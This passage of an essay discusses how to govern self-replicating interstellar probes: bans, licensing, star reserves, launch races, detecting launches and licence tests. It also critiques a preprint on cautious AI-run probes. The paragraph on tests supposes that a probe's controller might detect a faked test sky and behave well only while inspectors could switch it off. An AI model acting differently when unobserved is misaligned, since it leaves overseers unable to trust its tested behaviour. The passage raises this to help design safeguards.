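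On Gros's view, a policy for other stars could be little more than an order to stay away from complex life, but his argument about science, as noted earlier, doesn't hold for self-replicating probes. Schwartz's view implies that even a lifeless moon may have places that a probe should survey before it mines. This is harder to turn into a rule, since a machine would have to judge what future geologists might find interesting. Designers could adopt a modest version by having each probe record a site in detail before digging and leave part of every unusual formation untouched.

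A launch permitted for one planet may also affect others. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* describes a warning by McKay, Paul Davies and Pete Worden about using comets to carry life to a lifeless planet. Such a comet might seed its target and later contaminate inhabited worlds, even in another system, because its long-term path is almost impossible to predict. A licensing body would therefore have to consider every world a launch could reach.

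### The choices before launch

Sagan and Newman proposed the strictest choice, which is never to build self-replicating probes. According to a summary by Centauri Dreams, they reasoned that the machines would endanger their builders as well as every species they met. A complete ban is fairly easy to check, because inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a design was safe enough, but everybody would have to obey it indefinitely. One reader of the article replied that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, yet governments had 55,000 of them in 1990. A reader of Michaud's essay noted that a human colony is also a self-reproducing machine, since it can found daughter colonies that change over time. A ban on machines alone would still let people start the same kind of expansion by founding colonies.

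Michaud thinks expansion may stop by itself, because no human expansion has continued unchecked and no technological programme lasts forever. If the first probes found nothing habitable, a government might abandon the programme as the United States abandoned Apollo. That seems reasonable for a programme that needs funding every year, but self-replicating probes would need no more funding after the first launch.

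Waiting a century for wide agreement would add only 0.01 per cent to an exploration that takes a million years, and Bostrom's calculation would justify a far longer wait if it reduced the risk of human extinction even slightly. But agreement may never come, and any government could block the project by refusing to agree. After 58 years, a large minority of the world's states still had not ratified the Outer Space Treaty. Smaller expert bodies can move faster. COSPAR's panel put off new rules for the outer Solar System in 2024 because it lacked full consensus, but endorsed them in October 2025.

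Licensing would allow a launch once independent testers had approved the design. It could build on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which already requires states to authorise private missions. But a builder who was refused a licence in one country could apply in another with easier tests, so the launching states would need a common standard and would have to refuse to launch anything that failed it. The Foresight Institute's guideline against replication in an uncontrolled environment would rule out every interstellar design.

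States could also agree to put certain star systems off limits, such as all those where astronomers have detected a possible biosignature. A probe could obey such a list without being able to recognise life. It would need to identify each star by its spectrum and motion, because a star moving at 20 km per second relative to its neighbours travels about 67 light-years in a million years. The list would protect only worlds that looked promising from Earth before launch.

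A reserve would also have to comply with the Outer Space Treaty. Article I guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and Article II forbids states to appropriate them. States could still agree to stay away from a system, but they couldn't claim it or bind a country that had not agreed. Armed guards could breach Article IV, which bans weapons of mass destruction in space, if a weapon that can stop a starship counts as one.

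The last option is to send only probes that can't copy themselves. This would mean giving up on exploring the whole Galaxy, but perhaps not much else for a long time, because Valdes and Freitas found that such probes return information faster than self-replicating ones out to about 100 light-years. Inspectors would have to watch for probes that carry repair workshops, since a machine that can make all its own spare parts can almost copy itself.

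A temporary ban on self-replicating probes, while simple non-replicating ones are sent to nearby stars, looks better than any of these measures alone. The first reports would show how common life is and how well life detectors work, which the designers of a protection rule most need to know. If the results were discouraging, there would be no self-replicating probes already in flight to recall.

### Races between launchers

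Any of these plans can fail if a single group launches anyway. Suppose that 20 groups could build a probe, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its design is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will launch, even if none of them is reckless. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

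In his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson modelled a colonisation race in which colonists can differ in how long they stay at each stop, how many new ships they launch, and how fast and far those ships fly. Because nothing travels faster than light, nobody can control the whole frontier. Most colonists may prefer to settle down and save resources, but those at the frontier always descend from the ones who moved on fastest. Selection therefore favours colonists who use up resources to launch new ships quickly.

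A protection rule would be a handicap in such a race. Suppose each ten-light-year hop takes 1,100 years of building and flying, and probes that follow the rule spend another 100 years surveying each system before they mine it. After 10,000 light-years, they would be 100,000 years behind rivals that skip the survey, and those rivals would have reached every living world along the way first.

Two things weaken the incentive to rush. First, arriving early matters only if the first probe can keep control of a system or use up its material, and a probe limited to the material it needs for one visit does neither. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty also denies its owners any claim of sovereignty based on use or occupation. Second, a faster probe launched later can overtake an earlier one. If probes spend nearly all their time flying, a rival that leaves a century later at 11 per cent of light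 speed passes one flying at 10 per cent after 110 light-years.

Governments may believe they are in a race even if winning would gain them little. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make human catastrophe more likely. Settlements on different worlds could become hostile to each other, technology that moves asteroids could also aim them at Earth, and work in space could undo restraints that people had agreed to on Earth. He proposes giving up colonisation and using space mainly to protect and study Earth.

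Deudney's case is strongest for human settlements and weapons inside the Solar System. An interstellar probe seems less dangerous to the people who launch it, and Michaud calls it good news that a machine nobody controls would be very far away. But this lower risk makes a careless launch more likely, because most of the harm would fall on other worlds, which have no part in the decision. Sagan and Newman expected builders to hold back out of fear for their own safety. If that fear is mistaken, only concern for others or law can restrain them.

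### A prediction of cautious machines

Advanced AI might itself be careful enough to prevent runaway replication. In the June 2026 preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Ivliev predicts that an advanced civilisation's AI would regard uncontrolled replication as a major risk and allow only slow replication that can be audited. Its probes would be small and hard to detect, with limits on copying, local audits and conditions for shutting down. Ivliev estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having the necessary industry, but calls the estimate heuristic.

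The prediction is not based on observations of such machines. The paper contains no new data, and its calculations concern travel times, energy and numbers of probes. It cites searches that found no galaxy-wide industry, but they would also have found none if the Galaxy were empty. Ivliev's main conclusion is that probably no old civilisation close enough to reach us got to this stage, so by his own account there may be no cautious AI to study.

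His argument about motives also counts against the prediction. He says that civilisations have different values, so it is hard to believe that all of them would refuse to send probes, and that a single one could spread across a large region. But if values differ that much, it is equally hard to believe that every civilisation would audit its probes, and one that didn't would be enough to cause a runaway.

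Ivliev thinks that sending probes as a backup for civilisation is rational when

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value of its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the programme. He calculates that c is tiny, so almost any concern for survival justifies launching. The formula omits the harm the probes might do. If q is the chance that the programme goes wrong and H is the resulting damage, the condition becomes

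pV > c + qH

With c close to zero, the decision depends mostly on how pV compares with qH, and Ivliev doesn't estimate either q or H.

His "bounded growth" also resembles ordinary self-replication more than he suggests. Each successful probe would build two or three more from local material, which he describes as well below full von Neumann replication. But a population that repeatedly doubles or triples grows exponentially. His would stay bounded only if the probes were ordered to stop, and he assumes that the launching civilisation can shut down every one. He argues more convincingly that the dangers of uncontrolled replication don't rule out probes that copy themselves a limited number of times or not at all.

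### Detecting and stopping a launch

Whether other governments could detect a launch depends mainly on the size of the craft. The table gives the average power needed to bring each craft up to speed over four years, the time Freitas allows. The figures are minimums because they leave out wasted energy and fuel for braking.

| What is launched | Mass | Fraction of light speed | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
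| Ivliev's small seed probe | 10 kg | 0.01 | 0.4 megawatts |
| One of Ellery's factories | 20 tonnes | 0.01 | 0.7 gigawatts |
| Freitas's seed factory | 443 tonnes | 0.01 | 16 gigawatts |
| Freitas's whole probe | 560,000 tonnes | 0.12 | 3 million gigawatts |

Nobody could hide the launch of Freitas's probe, since its engine would release more than 1 per cent as much power as Earth receives from sunlight. A ten-kilogram probe would need only about as much power as a sports car, so telescopes could easily miss it. But nobody has designed a self-replicating factory anywhere near that small, so for now any credible probe would probably be large enough to detect.

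Stopping a probe after launch would be much harder. With steady acceleration, Freitas's probe would be travelling ten times as fast as Voyager 1 within a week. A radio order could catch up with it, but the probe would have to accept the order. Other governments would therefore need to act before launch, while the builders were making the craft and collecting its fuel.

Construction could be harder to detect than the launch. One of Ellery's factories uses two megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the sunlight that a one-kilometre asteroid absorbs in the main belt. A company could also have a good reason to put such a factory there, which is to mine metal, and the self-copying machinery it would use is most of what an interstellar probe needs. Monitoring would therefore have to begin with the first self-replicating mine, long before anyone attached an engine.

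Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, states must open their installations on celestial bodies to other parties' representatives, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Inspectors could therefore ask to see a factory on an asteroid, but the article doesn't cover a shipyard floating in space. Under Article XI, states agree to publish the nature and location of their space activities only as far as is "feasible and practicable", which leaves room for secrecy. An agreement on self-replicating probes would need compulsory inspections wherever the builders worked, and a shared power to stop a launch.

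### Tests for a licence

A licensing body could require builders to run a complete trial in the Solar System, with people watching each stage. The table lists some possible tests and the faults each would miss. There seems to be no published standard for such tests.

| Test | What would count as a pass | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build several generations on an asteroid | Every copy has the full rule and working instruments | Faults that are rare or take thousands of years to develop |
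| Survey unlabelled samples and sites, both living and sterile | The probe clears none of the places with life | Life unlike anything on Earth |
| Damage the memory, detector and counter on purpose | The probe stops mining and copying | Combinations of faults that nobody tried |
| Leave only forbidden material within reach | The probe waits or shuts down | Ways around the rule that appear in stranger systems |
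| Use up the generation counter | The last generation can't build a copy, even with plenty of material | A later redesign that avoids the counter |
| Order every copy to stop, with some out of contact | All of them stop within the set time | A stolen key or a false order centuries later |

The builders should not choose or score these tests. A second team could build a probe from the same plans with its own tools and compare the two, which might reveal a hidden fault in the first factory. Testers would have to keep some samples secret, because designers could otherwise train the life detector to recognise the test samples.

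If builders made the five generations suggested earlier, they would make 242 copies. If every copy kept the rule, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the loss rate was below about 1.2 per cent. To show directly that it was below one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion copies without a loss. Each of Freitas's probes takes 60 billion tonnes of ore, so that test would use up 75 asteroid belts. The builders would instead have to test the parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole, which works only if they know which parts can fail together.

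The trial would also take too long. Five generations of Freitas's factory would need about 5,000 years, even without any flights. Engineers could heat and irradiate parts to age them faster, but this may not reproduce the slow wear that Marinko and Kowald describe. A trial with a few hundred probes could not show how billions would interact, or what would happen when they met machines from another civilisation.

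A capable controller might behave differently once it had left the Solar System, where inspectors could switch it off. It could tell from the positions of the stars whether it had left. Testers could show it a false sky, but they would also have to fake its radio signals, the motions of nearby planets and centuries of travel. If the controller detected the deception, its good behaviour during the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A fixed controller with no memory of earlier inputs would be easier to trust in this respect.

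The tests can only check whether a probe follows its instructions. If the designers have wrongly decided that microbes don't matter, a probe could pass every test and still destroy microbial worlds. The licensing body would need to have people with no stake in the launch review that moral decision separately.
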